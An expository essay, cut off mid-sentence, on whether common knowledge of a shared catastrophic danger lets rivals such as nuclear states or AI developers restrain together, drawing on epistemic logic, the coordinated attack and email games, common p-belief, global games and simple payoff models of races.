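# Common knowledge of shared catastrophic risks and whether it lets rivals act together: nuclear weapons and AI

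## What common knowledge is, and what is claimed for it

Every member of a group can know of a danger without knowing that the others know. Suppose three rival laboratories are developing the same technology, and the head of each has privately concluded that it could end in disaster for all three. Each would hold back if she were confident that the other two would. But none of them has said anything, so each assumes the others are not worried and will continue, and she continues too.

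These three people have no common knowledge of the danger. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) says that David Hume was perhaps the first to argue, in 1740, that people can coordinate only if they know what to expect of one another. The economist Thomas Schelling returned to the problem in 1960, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis in his book *Convention* in 1969. Economists, computer scientists and linguists have since used the idea. It is relevant to nuclear weapons and AI because the parties racing to build either one may all be afraid of it, and they may have to recognise the danger openly before they can restrain the technology together. Open recognition may still not be enough.

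### Orders of knowledge

A laboratory head who has seen the danger has first-order knowledge of it. If she also knows that her rival has seen it, she has second-order knowledge, and if she knows that he knows that she has seen it, she has third-order knowledge. Mutual knowledge, the weakest condition on a whole group, requires only that everyone know the fact, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. In the encyclopedia's example, every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, and each may think she is the only one. When one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but his lateness goes from mutual to common knowledge.

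The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, wrote this down with two operators. Let *d* stand for "the technology is dangerous" and E(*d*) for "everyone knows that *d*". Putting a second E in front gives E(E(*d*)), or E²(*d*): everyone knows that everyone knows it. With *k* of them the formula is Eᵏ(*d*). Common knowledge, C(*d*), is the whole series at once:

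C(*d*) = E(*d*) and E²(*d*) and E³(*d*) and so on.

Each level implies the ones below it, and in general none implies the one above. The three laboratory heads have E(*d*) and lack E²(*d*).

An example from the philosopher Dan Greco, given in *Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017), shows that everyone can know a fact, and know that everyone knows it, without the fact being common knowledge. A professor asks her students to write down the name of a US state without conferring. If they all write the same one, and it is not the state they are in, each wins $10. Before they start, she announces that she grew up in Maine, which gives everyone an obvious answer. If she instead whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, they all know about Maine, but none has any reason to expect the others to write it. She could also whisper to each that she is telling everyone, but that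 each of the others believes herself to be the only one who knows. Everyone then knows that everyone knows (E²), but Maine is still a poor choice, because each student thinks the others have no reason to expect anyone else to write it.

Lederman is unsure whether any finite number of layers would be enough. The whispers get stranger and harder to follow with each layer, and this may explain some of the difference that readers feel. Philosophers also dispute whether real people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense, with endless layers.

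### The muddy children

The standard demonstration that the layers matter is a puzzle about children with mud on their faces. The puzzle may descend from a French parlour game in which players blacken each other's noses with burnt cork. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) quotes a description of the game from an 1823 edition of Rabelais.

Anne, Bill and Cath are three children who reason perfectly, and all of them know it. Anne and Bill have mud on their foreheads, and Cath does not. Each child can see the other two faces but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy," and then repeatedly asks anyone who knows whether they are muddy to step forward. The children respond simultaneously each time.

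| Request | Anne (muddy) | Bill (muddy) | Cath (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees mud on Bill, so the father may have meant only him. Stays. | Sees mud on Anne, so the father may have meant only her. Stays. | Sees mud on both. Stays. |
| 2 | Had she been clean, Bill would have stepped forward at request 1. He did not, so she is muddy. Steps forward. | Reasons the same way about Anne. Steps forward. | Cannot yet tell whether there are two muddy faces or three. Stays. |
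| 3 | | | With three muddy faces nobody would have moved at request 2. She is clean. Steps forward. |

The father's announcement matters even though all three children could already see mud. Anne's conclusion depends on what Bill would have done had she been clean. He would have seen two clean faces and, having heard the announcement, realised at once that he was muddy. Without the announcement, he would have had no reason to think that anyone was muddy, so he would have stayed put, exactly as he did in fact. Anne could then learn nothing from his staying put, nor he from hers, however many times their father asked.

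Here *m* means "at least one child is muddy". Before the announcement, E(*m*) holds but E²(*m*) does not, because Anne knows *m* but cannot rule out that Bill sees only clean faces. The announcement makes E²(*m*) true. Halpern and Moses show that *k* muddy children need Eᵏ(*m*) to work out their condition, and that Eᵏ⁻¹(*m*), which they have before the announcement, is not enough. So twenty muddy children would need E²⁰(*m*). The father's announcement gives the children common knowledge of *m*, which is more than they need. A group that succeeds with common knowledge might therefore have succeeded with less.

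The remark also has to be public. Halpern and Moses point out that it would not have helped if the father had taken each child aside, without the others noticing, and told her the same thing. Van Ditmarsch describes a subtler failure. The father promises each child an envelope with truthful information about the mud, but doesn't say when it will come. All three envelopes arrive before his first request. Yet neither muddy child ever steps forward, because at the second request Anne cannot tell whether Bill stayed put because he saw her muddy face or because his envelope was late.

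### How one event creates every order

Nobody could reach common knowledge by confirming one layer after another, since there is always a further one. Lewis's answer was to look for a single state of affairs that generates them all. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes his 1969 definition, which has three conditions. Suppose that the three laboratory heads sit around a table while an engineer reports a frightening test result. The briefing is what Lewis called a basis for common knowledge of the danger if

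1. everyone has reason to believe that the briefing is taking place;
2. the briefing gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe this;
3. the briefing gives everyone reason to believe that the technology is dangerous.

The first and last conditions give each head reason to believe in the danger. If each also has reason to think the others draw conclusions much as she does, she can apply the same inference to them. They have reason to believe that the briefing is taking place, so they too have reason to believe in the danger. They can make this inference about her as well, and she can work out that they can, which gives the next order, and so on. These reasons exist even if no one thinks through them all.

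For rivals, the weak point is the added premise that both sides draw the same conclusions. Vromen notes that Lewis never proved the step that rests on this premise, and treats that step as an axiom. If two governments attend the same briefing, and one reads the test as a warning while the other reads it as a bluff, they have common knowledge of the briefing but not of any danger. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because what people have reason to believe in this way need not be knowledge, or even true.

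Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge for two people by the same endless series, and his mathematics provides a way to check for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation, one starts a list with the actual situation and adds every situation that somebody cannot rule out. One then adds every situation that somebody could not rule out if one of *those* were the case, and continues until there is nothing new to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every situation on the list. When Anne and Bill are muddy, Anne cannot rule out that only Bill is. If only Bill were muddy, he could not rule out that nobody is. So before the father speaks, the list includes the situation in which all three faces are clean, and "at least one of you is muddy" is not common knowledge, although every child knows it. His announcement removes that situation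 from the list.

Aumann used the definition to prove that two people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now give different probabilities to the same event. Rivals who openly put different odds on a catastrophe must therefore have started from different prior probabilities or lack common knowledge of each other's odds. They may have common knowledge only that both sides think the situation is dangerous.

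In the theory, a public event is one that cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. Everyone sees it and sees that everyone else sees it too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *From Game Theory to Gossip*, uses the story of the emperor's new clothes. The boy who calls out that the emperor is naked tells the onlookers nothing they cannot already see, but after he has spoken, each of them knows that the others know. Demonstrations frighten autocrats because every protester can likewise see the crowd and see that the others see it. The political scientist Michael Chwe made the argument about ceremonies earlier, in *Rational Ritual* (2001). *From weddings to football the value of communal activities*, an article on that book, gives the example of a presidential inauguration, where everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching and so knows whom the others accept as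 president.

### Two kinds of game

Whether common knowledge changes what rivals do depends on what they want. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose either to restrain, which means holding the technology back, or to race. In an assurance game, each prefers to restrain if it is confident enough that the other will. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but only smaller game alone. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's listed first.

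| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A does best to restrain (4 against 3). If B races, A does best to race (2 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither side gains by switching alone. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, restraining is worth 4*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. A does better to restrain when *q* is above two-thirds. B faces the same calculation, so A's confidence in B depends on A's guess about B's confidence in A, and so on. Two sides that both prefer mutual restraint can end up racing because each fears that the other will race out of fear.

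In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated. The game in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Each side then does better by racing, whether its rival restrains (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Common knowledge of those payoffs only makes each side more certain that the other will race.

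Pinker drew the same contrast in an interview with the political writer Yascha Mounk. He said promises are empty in a prisoner's dilemma, but a promise to cooperate in a stag hunt is self-reinforcing, because a hunter who expects the other to keep his word has no reason to break his own. That may be slightly too hopeful for the payoffs above, because a side that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races, so it too has a motive to promise restraint. A promise therefore gives each side a reason to restrain only if the side receiving it believes it.

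### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Pinker writes that common knowledge "is necessary for coordination". The description of Chwe's book at the digital library Hoopla likewise says that a group "must form" common knowledge to act together. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, a survey of the theory, more cautiously calls it "often a necessary condition". Applied to a shared danger, such statements fail to distinguish three claims: that common knowledge of the danger is necessary for rivals to restrain themselves jointly, that it is sufficient, and that it only makes joint restraint more likely.

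The claim that common knowledge is necessary would fail if, in even one case, two rivals both held back because of the danger while at least one of them did not know that the other saw it. Their reasons for holding back matter. Lewis did not count matching choices made by luck as a convention, and similarly, two states that each drop a weapon because it costs too much have not restrained it together. A side that would hold back whatever its rival did is a poor test, because it needs to know nothing about the rival. Knowledge can also fall between private and common. Rivals who succeeded with third-order knowledge and nothing higher would refute the strict claim, but not the milder one that each must know something about what the other knows.

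Pinker himself seems to accept that rivals could act together without literal common knowledge. He told Mounk that people often solve coordination problems without it, by settling on whatever stands out. Schelling's example was a couple who lose each other in New York and both think of the clock at Grand Central Station. Pinker's firmer point is that only common knowledge can *guarantee* that they meet, but rivals can succeed without a guarantee.

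Cases where rivals openly acknowledged the danger to each other and kept racing count strongly against the claim that common knowledge is sufficient. The two games show how this could happen. Racing while the other side holds back may be too advantageous, or each side may accept the danger but doubt that the other will hold back. In the assurance game, "both race" is just as stable after the danger becomes common knowledge as it was before. A defender can reply that the rivals needed common knowledge of something more, such as that each would hold back. But this makes the claim nearly empty, because rivals who commonly know that all of them will hold back are already going to do so. To be testable, the claim has to specify in advance what the parties must commonly know, and the danger and its rough size are a fair choice.

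Only a comparison between similar groups, some learning of the danger publicly and others privately, can refute the claim that common knowledge helps. The claim fails if the groups that learn publicly show restraint no more often than the others, and they might even show it less often. Koessler finds that common knowledge can do harm in various problems of cooperation and negotiation, and the centipede game suggests one way knowing more about a partner can hurt. Two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. With the payoffs given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both would expect 3 if each could trust the other to continue throughout. But whoever moves last does better by stopping, so the player who moves just before does better by stopping first, and so on back to the start, where the first player stops and both get 1. This reasoning requires several orders of knowledge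 about the game and about each other's rationality, so players who knew less about each other would have less reason to stop at once.

The comparison is harder to make outside the laboratory. Leaders who already intend to hold back are probably the most likely to speak openly about the danger, so restraint could repeatedly follow public acknowledgement even if the acknowledgement did not cause it.

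## Proofs about how much rivals must know of each other's knowledge

Given what two rivals want and what each can observe, mathematics can show, without historical evidence, whether they could ever act together and how much each would have to know about the other's knowledge. The answer depends on how much risk each side will accept. Rivals who insist on certainty need full common knowledge, which they cannot get by sending messages that might get lost. If they will accept good odds instead, they need something weaker, which a single message can sometimes provide.

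### The coordinated attack

The best-known proof is about two generals, for whom attacking is the cooperative act, as restraint is for rivals with a dangerous technology. Halpern and Moses take the problem from Gray, who introduced it in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley that holds the enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and General A can propose one only by sending a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

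Suppose the messenger gets through. B now knows of the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack yet. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. So A must send an acknowledgement in turn. Each delivery adds one order of knowledge but leaves the sender of the latest message unsure whether it arrived, so the generals cannot attack even if every message gets through.

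Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of deliveries is enough for a joint attack. With none, B never hears of the plan, so there is no joint attack. Suppose that *k* deliveries are not enough but *k* + 1 would be. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither division may ever attack alone, the other general has to attack even if that message gets lost. Both would then attack after only *k* deliveries, which contradicts the assumption.

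The generals lack common knowledge. If a plan guarantees that neither ever attacks alone, a general who is attacking can infer that the other is attacking too. Each can also infer that the other has drawn this conclusion, and so on through every order, so whenever both attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Halpern and Moses then prove that, over a channel that can lose any message, the only facts that can become common knowledge are those that would have been common knowledge if no message had arrived. For example, two people with a shared clock can have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock without exchanging messages.

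Even perfectly reliable messengers may not produce common knowledge. Suppose that every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and that nobody can tell which. The sender has to wait a second before knowing that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell whether the message has only just been sent, so he has to wait a second after it arrives before knowing that the sender knows he has it. The sender has to allow for a late arrival as well as that wait, which makes two seconds. Each further round of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so the two never reach common knowledge. If the message always took exactly one second, they would have it after one second. Halpern and Moses accept the odd consequence that, strictly speaking, the father in the muddy children puzzle does not create common knowledge either, because the children may take in his remark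 at slightly different moments.

They suggest that real generals can probably coordinate without a guarantee that both divisions will attack, and that it is easy to design a plan under which, if one division attacks, the other very probably does too.

### The electronic mail game

Good odds that a message will arrive may be enough when one commander gives both generals their orders, but not when each general decides alone. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, consider a version in which only A learns whether the enemy is unprepared. If both generals can be relied on to follow orders, and messengers seldom get lost, the best orders are for A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and for B to attack whenever a message arrives. But nobody commands two rival governments. If A sends the message and hears nothing back, A may prefer to stay in camp, whatever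 the plan was, and B can foresee this.

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how much damage that can do. His game can be restated for two rivals and a dangerous technology. At the start, the danger is equally likely to be real or unreal. If it is real, the payoffs are those of the assurance game: each side gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 3 and a side that restrains alone gets 0. If it is unreal, each side gets 3 for racing and 0 for restraining, whatever the other does.

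Only A finds out whether the danger is real. If it is, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. Any message that arrives triggers an automatic reply, but each message has probability *e* of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each side then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and chooses whether to restrain or race.

Suppose A has sent its first message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and B's reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that A's own message got lost is therefore

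*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*).

With *e* = 0.1 this is 0.526, so the chance that B received the message is only 0.474. This is far below the 90 per cent chance that any one message arrives, because silence is evidence of a loss and the earlier message could be lost first. The table sets out the reasoning step by step, starting with the side that knows least.

| Who, and what it has seen | What it concludes | Choice |
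|---|---|---|
| A, told that the danger is unreal | Racing is worth 3 and restraining 0. | Races |
| B, no message | The danger is unreal with probability 0.909. Restraining is worth at most 0.36, racing at least 2.9. | Races |
| A, danger real, no reply | With probability 0.526 B received nothing, and so races. | Races |
| B, one message received, nothing after its reply | With probability 0.526 its reply got lost, so A is in the position above and races. | Races |
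| A, one reply received, nothing after its next message | With probability 0.526 that message got lost, so B is in the position above and races. | Races |

In the third row, A's best case is that B restrains whenever the message arrived. Restraining is then worth 4 × 0.474, or 1.89, to A, and racing is worth 2 + 0.474, or 2.47, so A races. The rows continue without end, and each later one repeats the calculation with the roles exchanged, so neither side ever restrains, however many messages get through. When the danger is real, the first ten messages all arrive about 35 per cent of the time. Both sides then know of the danger, know that the other knows, and so on up to the tenth order, but they still behave as they would if B had never heard of it.

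More reliable equipment makes no difference. Even if only one message in a thousand got lost, a side waiting for a reply would put the odds that its last message had arrived at slightly less than even, and it needs odds of two to one. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that the failure persists when messages are timed more realistically. It also persists with more than two players who meet publicly, as long as they never all meet together.

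### Why fewer messages can work better

Morris and Shin show that rivals can act together without common knowledge, although Rubinstein's result is sometimes taken to mean that anything less is useless to them. They attribute the failure in his example to the messaging system, which they call "naive". In their alternative, A sends one message and B sends no confirmation. With the same payoffs and the same loss rate, A now puts the probability that B received the message at 0.9, and A learns nothing from the silence afterwards because no reply was due. If A expects B to restrain on receiving the message, restraining is worth 3.6 to A and racing is worth 2.9. If the message arrives, B knows that the danger is real and that A is restraining, so B restrains too. When the danger is real, both now restrain nine times in ten.

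Confirmations make joint restraint less likely. If both sides know in advance that the exchange will end after a fixed number of messages, whoever sends the last one expects no reply and can be 90 per cent confident that it arrived. But a side that does not receive a reply it expects will race, so the rivals can both hold back only if every message arrives. The chance of that is 81 per cent with one confirmation, 35 per cent with a limit of ten messages, and zero with no limit.

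A go-between can have a similar effect. In *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"*, two players can coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way, instead of leaving one to inform the other, and messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a scientific body writes separately to two governments about a danger, and each letter has a 10 per cent chance of going astray. A government that receives its letter can be 90 per cent confident that the other has one too, so both can restrain themselves, although neither knows for certain that the other has been told.

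These examples count against the strict claim that common knowledge is necessary. The rivals restrain together because of the danger, and in the one-message case A does not even know that B knows of it. They take a risk, because one time in ten A restrains alone and gets nothing. Mutual restraint is also only one of the stable outcomes. If each side expects the other to race no matter what messages arrive, both race.

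### Common p-belief

The number of orders of knowledge is the wrong measure of how close two rivals are to common knowledge, because a hundred confirmed messages give them a hundred orders but no reason for restraint, while one unconfirmed message can give them a reason. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a better measure, common *p*-belief. For a given probability *p*, a fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone's doing so, and so on. This still requires infinitely many orders, but it allows some doubt at each one.

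In the assurance game, a side does best to restrain itself when it gives a probability of at least two-thirds to the other side's restraint, so the value of *p* that matters is two-thirds. Suppose that anyone who has heard the news is sure of the danger and unsure only whether the other side has heard. Suppose also that both sides follow the rule "restrain exactly when the danger is common 2/3-belief". Morris and Shin point out that when something is common *p*-belief, everyone also gives a probability of at least *p* to its being common *p*-belief. When the danger is common 2/3-belief, each side therefore gives a probability of at least two-thirds to the other's restraint, and does best to follow the rule. A side that also doubted the danger itself would need more confidence in its rival, because racing is the better choice if the danger is unreal.

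After one unconfirmed message arrives, the danger is common 0.9-belief. B is certain that both sides have the news, A is 90 per cent sure of it, and these probabilities are the same at every higher order of belief. In the electronic mail game, the danger is never common 2/3-belief. Both sides believe in the danger once the first message arrives, but A needs a reply to be at least two-thirds confident that B believes in it. B then needs another message to be that confident that A believes this, and each further order of belief requires one more message. The same holds for any *p* of one-half or above.

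The result changes when the required probability of the other side's restraint falls below one-half, and that requirement depends on the payoffs. Suppose holding back alone were less ruinous, worth 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint would then be the better choice whenever the other side restrained with probability of at least one-third. A side still waiting for a reply has a probability of 0.474, which exceeds one-third, so both could restrain as soon as the first message arrived, without endless confirmations.

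Morris and Shin report a general theorem for such cases. If a fact has probability 1 − *δ* at the outset, and both sides start from the same prior probabilities, then for any *p* below one-half it is common *p*-belief with probability at least

1 − *δ*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*).

With *p* at one-third, this lower bound is 1 − 2*δ*, so a danger that both sides initially thought 95 per cent likely would be common 1/3-belief at least 90 per cent of the time, however badly they communicated. Making it safer for one rival to hold back alone may therefore do as much good as improving what each knows about the other.

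All of these results assume that each side has only a few choices. Morris and Shin give an example in which two people must each pick a point on a street with a bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They want to meet, ideally at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability *e*. Each does best to stand at the average of the places where the other may be, so each person's wet and dry positions must be 1 − 2*e* times as far apart as the other's. If *e* = 0.1, each distance must be 0.8 times the other, which is possible only if both are zero. The two can therefore do no better than meet at one fixed spot in all weathers.

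If this carries over to rivals, a yes-or-no agreement to stop can work with common *p*-belief, but an agreement to adjust the degree of restraint to the latest evidence may need common knowledge. The example is extreme, though, because each person's place on the street matters only in relation to the other's. A government that benefits directly from matching its own caution to the danger would keep responding to the evidence.

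### Small private doubts

Lost messages are a contrived source of doubt. More often, two rivals form slightly different estimates of how bad the same danger is. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied games of this kind, which they called global games, where each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give an investment example that can easily be recast as a choice between restraint and racing. Let *s* measure how strongly the danger favours restraint. Racing is always worth 0. Restraining is worth *s* if the other side restrains too, and *s* − 1 if it races. When *s* is above 1, each side does best to restrain whatever the other does, and when *s* is below 0, each does best to race. In between, the rivals have an assurance game. If they had common knowledge of *s*, mutual restraint and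 mutual racing would each be stable.

Now suppose that each side's only clue to the value of *s* is its own estimate, which has a small error. Each side then thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below its own as above it.

1. A side whose estimate is below 0 races.
2. A side whose estimate is just above 0 gives nearly even odds to its rival's being below 0, and so racing. Restraining is worth about 0 − ½, so it races as well.
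3. A side whose estimate is slightly higher faces the same odds against a rival who is now known to race at that lower level. It races too, and the argument continues upwards until the estimate reaches ½, where restraining against an even chance is worth exactly 0.

The same argument works downward from high estimates. A side whose estimate is above 1 restrains. A side just below 1 sees nearly even odds that its rival will restrain, so it restrains too, and this reasoning continues down to ½. The only remaining strategy is to restrain above ½ and race below it. Two rivals who both estimate *s* at 0.4, with errors of a hundredth, each know that mutual restraint would be better for both, but they race anyway, and smaller errors would not change this.

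The action that survives is the risk-dominant one, which in a symmetric game like this one is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to take either action. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that it survives in all games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink to zero. In the assurance table, if the rival is equally likely to restrain or race, restraining is worth 2 and racing 2.5. Racing is therefore risk-dominant, even though mutual restraint is worth twice as much as mutual racing. Equivalently, the threshold of two-thirds is above one-half. Morris and Shin mention that van Damme later connected this effect of a "grain of doubt" to Schelling's analysis of surprise attack.

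The theorem depends on the extreme cases, because the upward argument can't start unless some estimate is low enough to make racing best whatever the rival does. The theorem is also weaker with more players or actions. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that one outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors.

### Why a public warning weighs more than a private one

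A public warning informs each side about the danger and also about what the other side has heard. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, measured the difference this makes. Each member of a large population chooses a number, and loses by being far from the truth and by being far from everyone else. Each has one public signal and one private signal. If *r* is the weight a person puts on matching the others, *α* the precision of the public signal and *β* that of the private one, the public signal receives a share of

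*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*))

in the person's choice, and the private signal receives the rest. Suppose that the two are equally precise. A person who cares only about the truth (*r* = 0) gives each of them half. With *r* at one-half the public signal gets two-thirds, and with *r* at 0.9 it gets 91 per cent. Nobody is being gullible. The public signal is simply the better guide to what others will do.

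This supports the milder claim that open recognition of a danger helps rivals act together. But an error in a public signal moves everyone at once. Morris and Shin find that more precise public information can therefore leave people worse off, particularly when their private information is already good. Their model concerns a crowd choosing numbers rather than two governments deciding whether to race. Still, a public false alarm or false reassurance should do more damage than the same mistake in a secret briefing.

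A public signal can also undo the global-game result that only one outcome survives, because that result requires private information to be accurate enough relative to public information. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list among the criticisms of the theory that public information that arises on its own, such as market prices, can coordinate people and bring back more than one stable outcome. Rivals at an estimate of 0.4 would race if they had only their private doubts. A sufficiently clear public warning makes mutual restraint possible again, although mutual racing remains possible too.

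### Whether anyone ever has common knowledge

The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge, even when they are looking at the same thing in plain view. Sbardolini (2024) sets out the argument in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* with an example in which two people face a sailboat whose mast is three metres tall. The mast is obviously taller than one metre, and each person can see the other looking at it.

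But eyesight is imperfect. If the mast looks 3 metres tall to the first person, then for all she knows it looks 2.99 metres tall to the second. If it did look 2.99 metres tall to him, then for all he knew it would look 2.98 metres tall to her. After two hundred steps the chain reaches a mast that looks one metre tall, so the two people do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than one metre. Two governments that read the same alarming test result could be in the same position if each thinks the other might find it slightly less alarming.

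One reply is that common *p*-belief is enough for practical purposes. This answers the worry about lost messages well, as the single unconfirmed message shows. It is a weaker answer to the sailboat argument, and Sbardolini notes that versions of Lederman's argument can be raised against probabilistic common belief too. Global games suggest when those versions succeed. They succeed if each person thinks the other's impression is as likely to be below her own as above it, whatever her own is. Someone whose impression is at the bottom of any range then gives at most even odds that the other's is within that range, so common 2/3-belief breaks down step by step, as common knowledge does. If the possibilities are far apart, such as a tall ship and an empty harbour, there are no small steps between them for the argument to follow, and common *p*-belief survives. Rivals are therefore better placed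 when the sign of danger is a distinct event, such as an explosion or a joint declaration, than when it is a reading on a continuous scale.

Another reply appeals to the limits of human reasoning. Lederman himself conjectures that a few orders are enough to describe what public information does for ordinary people. In the electronic mail game, a side that follows the table for only three or four rows never concludes that the tenth message is worthless. If both sides stop there, they can show restraint after ten messages and do better than two perfect reasoners. How deeply people reason in practice is a question for experiments. But success then depends on each side's guess about where the other stops, and a government whose analysts' job is to think one step further may decide against restraint.

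Sbardolini accepts that ordinary people lack common knowledge, but argues that the theories which rely on it are about ideally rational people, who are not ignorant of one another's minds in the way the sailboat argument requires. This protects the theories from that argument, but on his own account they then make no predictions about how people like us behave. His defense therefore seems unhelpful here, since the question is what actual rivals need.

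### What the proofs say about necessity

Halpern and Moses proved that common knowledge is necessary for parties who will act only if certain that the other is acting too. The parties need common knowledge of the joint action, that both are attacking or that both are showing restraint. Common knowledge of the danger alone would not be enough.

Rivals who will accept some risk need less, though they still need beliefs at every order. Suppose that the danger is real and both sides are restraining, with the payoffs used above. Restraint is worthwhile for A only if A assigns a probability of at least two-thirds to the danger being real and B restraining. Since A knows its own choice, it is at least two-thirds confident that the danger is real and both sides are restraining. The same goes for B. If each believes the other restrains only on this condition, each is also at least two-thirds confident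 that the other is this confident, and so on without end. In this game, mutual restraint in the face of a real danger therefore requires common 2/3-belief that the danger is real and both sides are restraining. Morris and Shin report the general result that some such common *p*-belief is necessary for approximate coordination among parties who each pursue their own interests, and sufficient to make it possible but not to guarantee it.

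The step from one order of belief to the next assumes that each side thinks its rival decides by calculating from these payoffs. If A thinks B may hold back on principle, or because B's voters insist, A can be two-thirds confident of B's restraint without any view about what B believes of A. A single estimate of what B will do then replaces the endless series of beliefs. Many governments probably think about each other in something closer to this way, which is one reason to doubt that real restraint always depends on beliefs at every order.

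The proofs also assume that both sides know what game they are in. If B is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race no matter what it knows about A. A government that puts the chance of facing such a rival above one in three does better to race, even if both sides have common knowledge of the danger.

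## Models of races in which everyone can lose

The shared danger partly determines which game two rivals are in. A catastrophe that would hit both makes racing less attractive, and a high enough risk of it turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If each rival adds enough risk by racing, both do best to hold back, whatever they expect the other to do. Whether common knowledge of the danger matters therefore depends on the payoffs.

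### Adding a shared loss

In a prisoner's dilemma between A and B, each side might get 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Racing could also cause a disaster in which each side loses 20, whoever caused it. If only one side races, the disaster has a probability of 0.15, so each side loses 3 on average. If both race, the probability is 0.20 and each loses 4 on average.

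| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

A now does best to restrain if B restrains (4 against 3) and to race if B races (−2 against −3), so this is an assurance game. Compared with racing, restraint raises A's payoff by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 1 in the second. A therefore does at least as well by restraining as by racing if B is at least 50% likely to restrain.

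Other probabilities produce other games, even with the same loss of 20:

| Chance of disaster with one racer, with two | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.15, 0.20 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 | Assurance game |
| 0.15, 0.30 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −4 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

Leaving the disaster aside, racing always brings a side 2 more than restraint. With a loss of 20 in a disaster, an extra 0.1 of risk cancels that gain, so A does better to race only if its racing adds less than 0.1. If B restrains, A's racing adds the whole risk of a single racer, which is 0.15 in the assurance game, so A does better to restrain. If B races, most of the risk is already there and A adds only the difference between one racer and two, which is 0.05, so A does better to race too.

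With chances of 0.05 and 0.20, the order is reversed. Each side then wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, a situation game theorists call chicken. Both can fully understand the danger and still disagree about who should give way.

The size of the loss matters as well. If the chances stay at 0.15 and 0.20 but the loss from a disaster is 30 instead of 20, a side will hold back if it sees only a one-in-six chance that its rival will too. If the loss is above 40, a side will hold back whatever it expects its rival to do. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if the loss is below about 13.

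Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a similar game, in which two players each decide whether to let an AI design a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on. A player who starts this process gets a benefit of 1 but does expected damage *r* to both players. If the damage from two such processes adds up, then at *r* = 1/4 both players start and both gain. At *r* = 3/4 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at *r* = 3/2 neither has any reason to start. If instead such processes either always end humanity or never do, and nobody knows which, then a second process adds no danger, and at *r* = 3/2 the players are in a stag hunt. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these extremes.

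Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone. But if one tenant is lighting candles and the house is flammable, it will burn down anyway, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds this outcome crazy, and his best explanation for it is habit. The tenants have always lit tiny, harmless candles, and when the shops suddenly stock only large ones, each still expects the other to keep lighting them. AI developers may likewise expect one another to race because they had little reason to stop when systems were less dangerous.

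### A side that believes in the danger and races anyway

In the assurance game with a loss of 20, a side that does not believe in the danger sees the original prisoner's dilemma and races. Suppose that A and B have each privately concluded that the danger is real, but A thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that B believes in it. B will then restrain with a probability of at most 0.4, so for A

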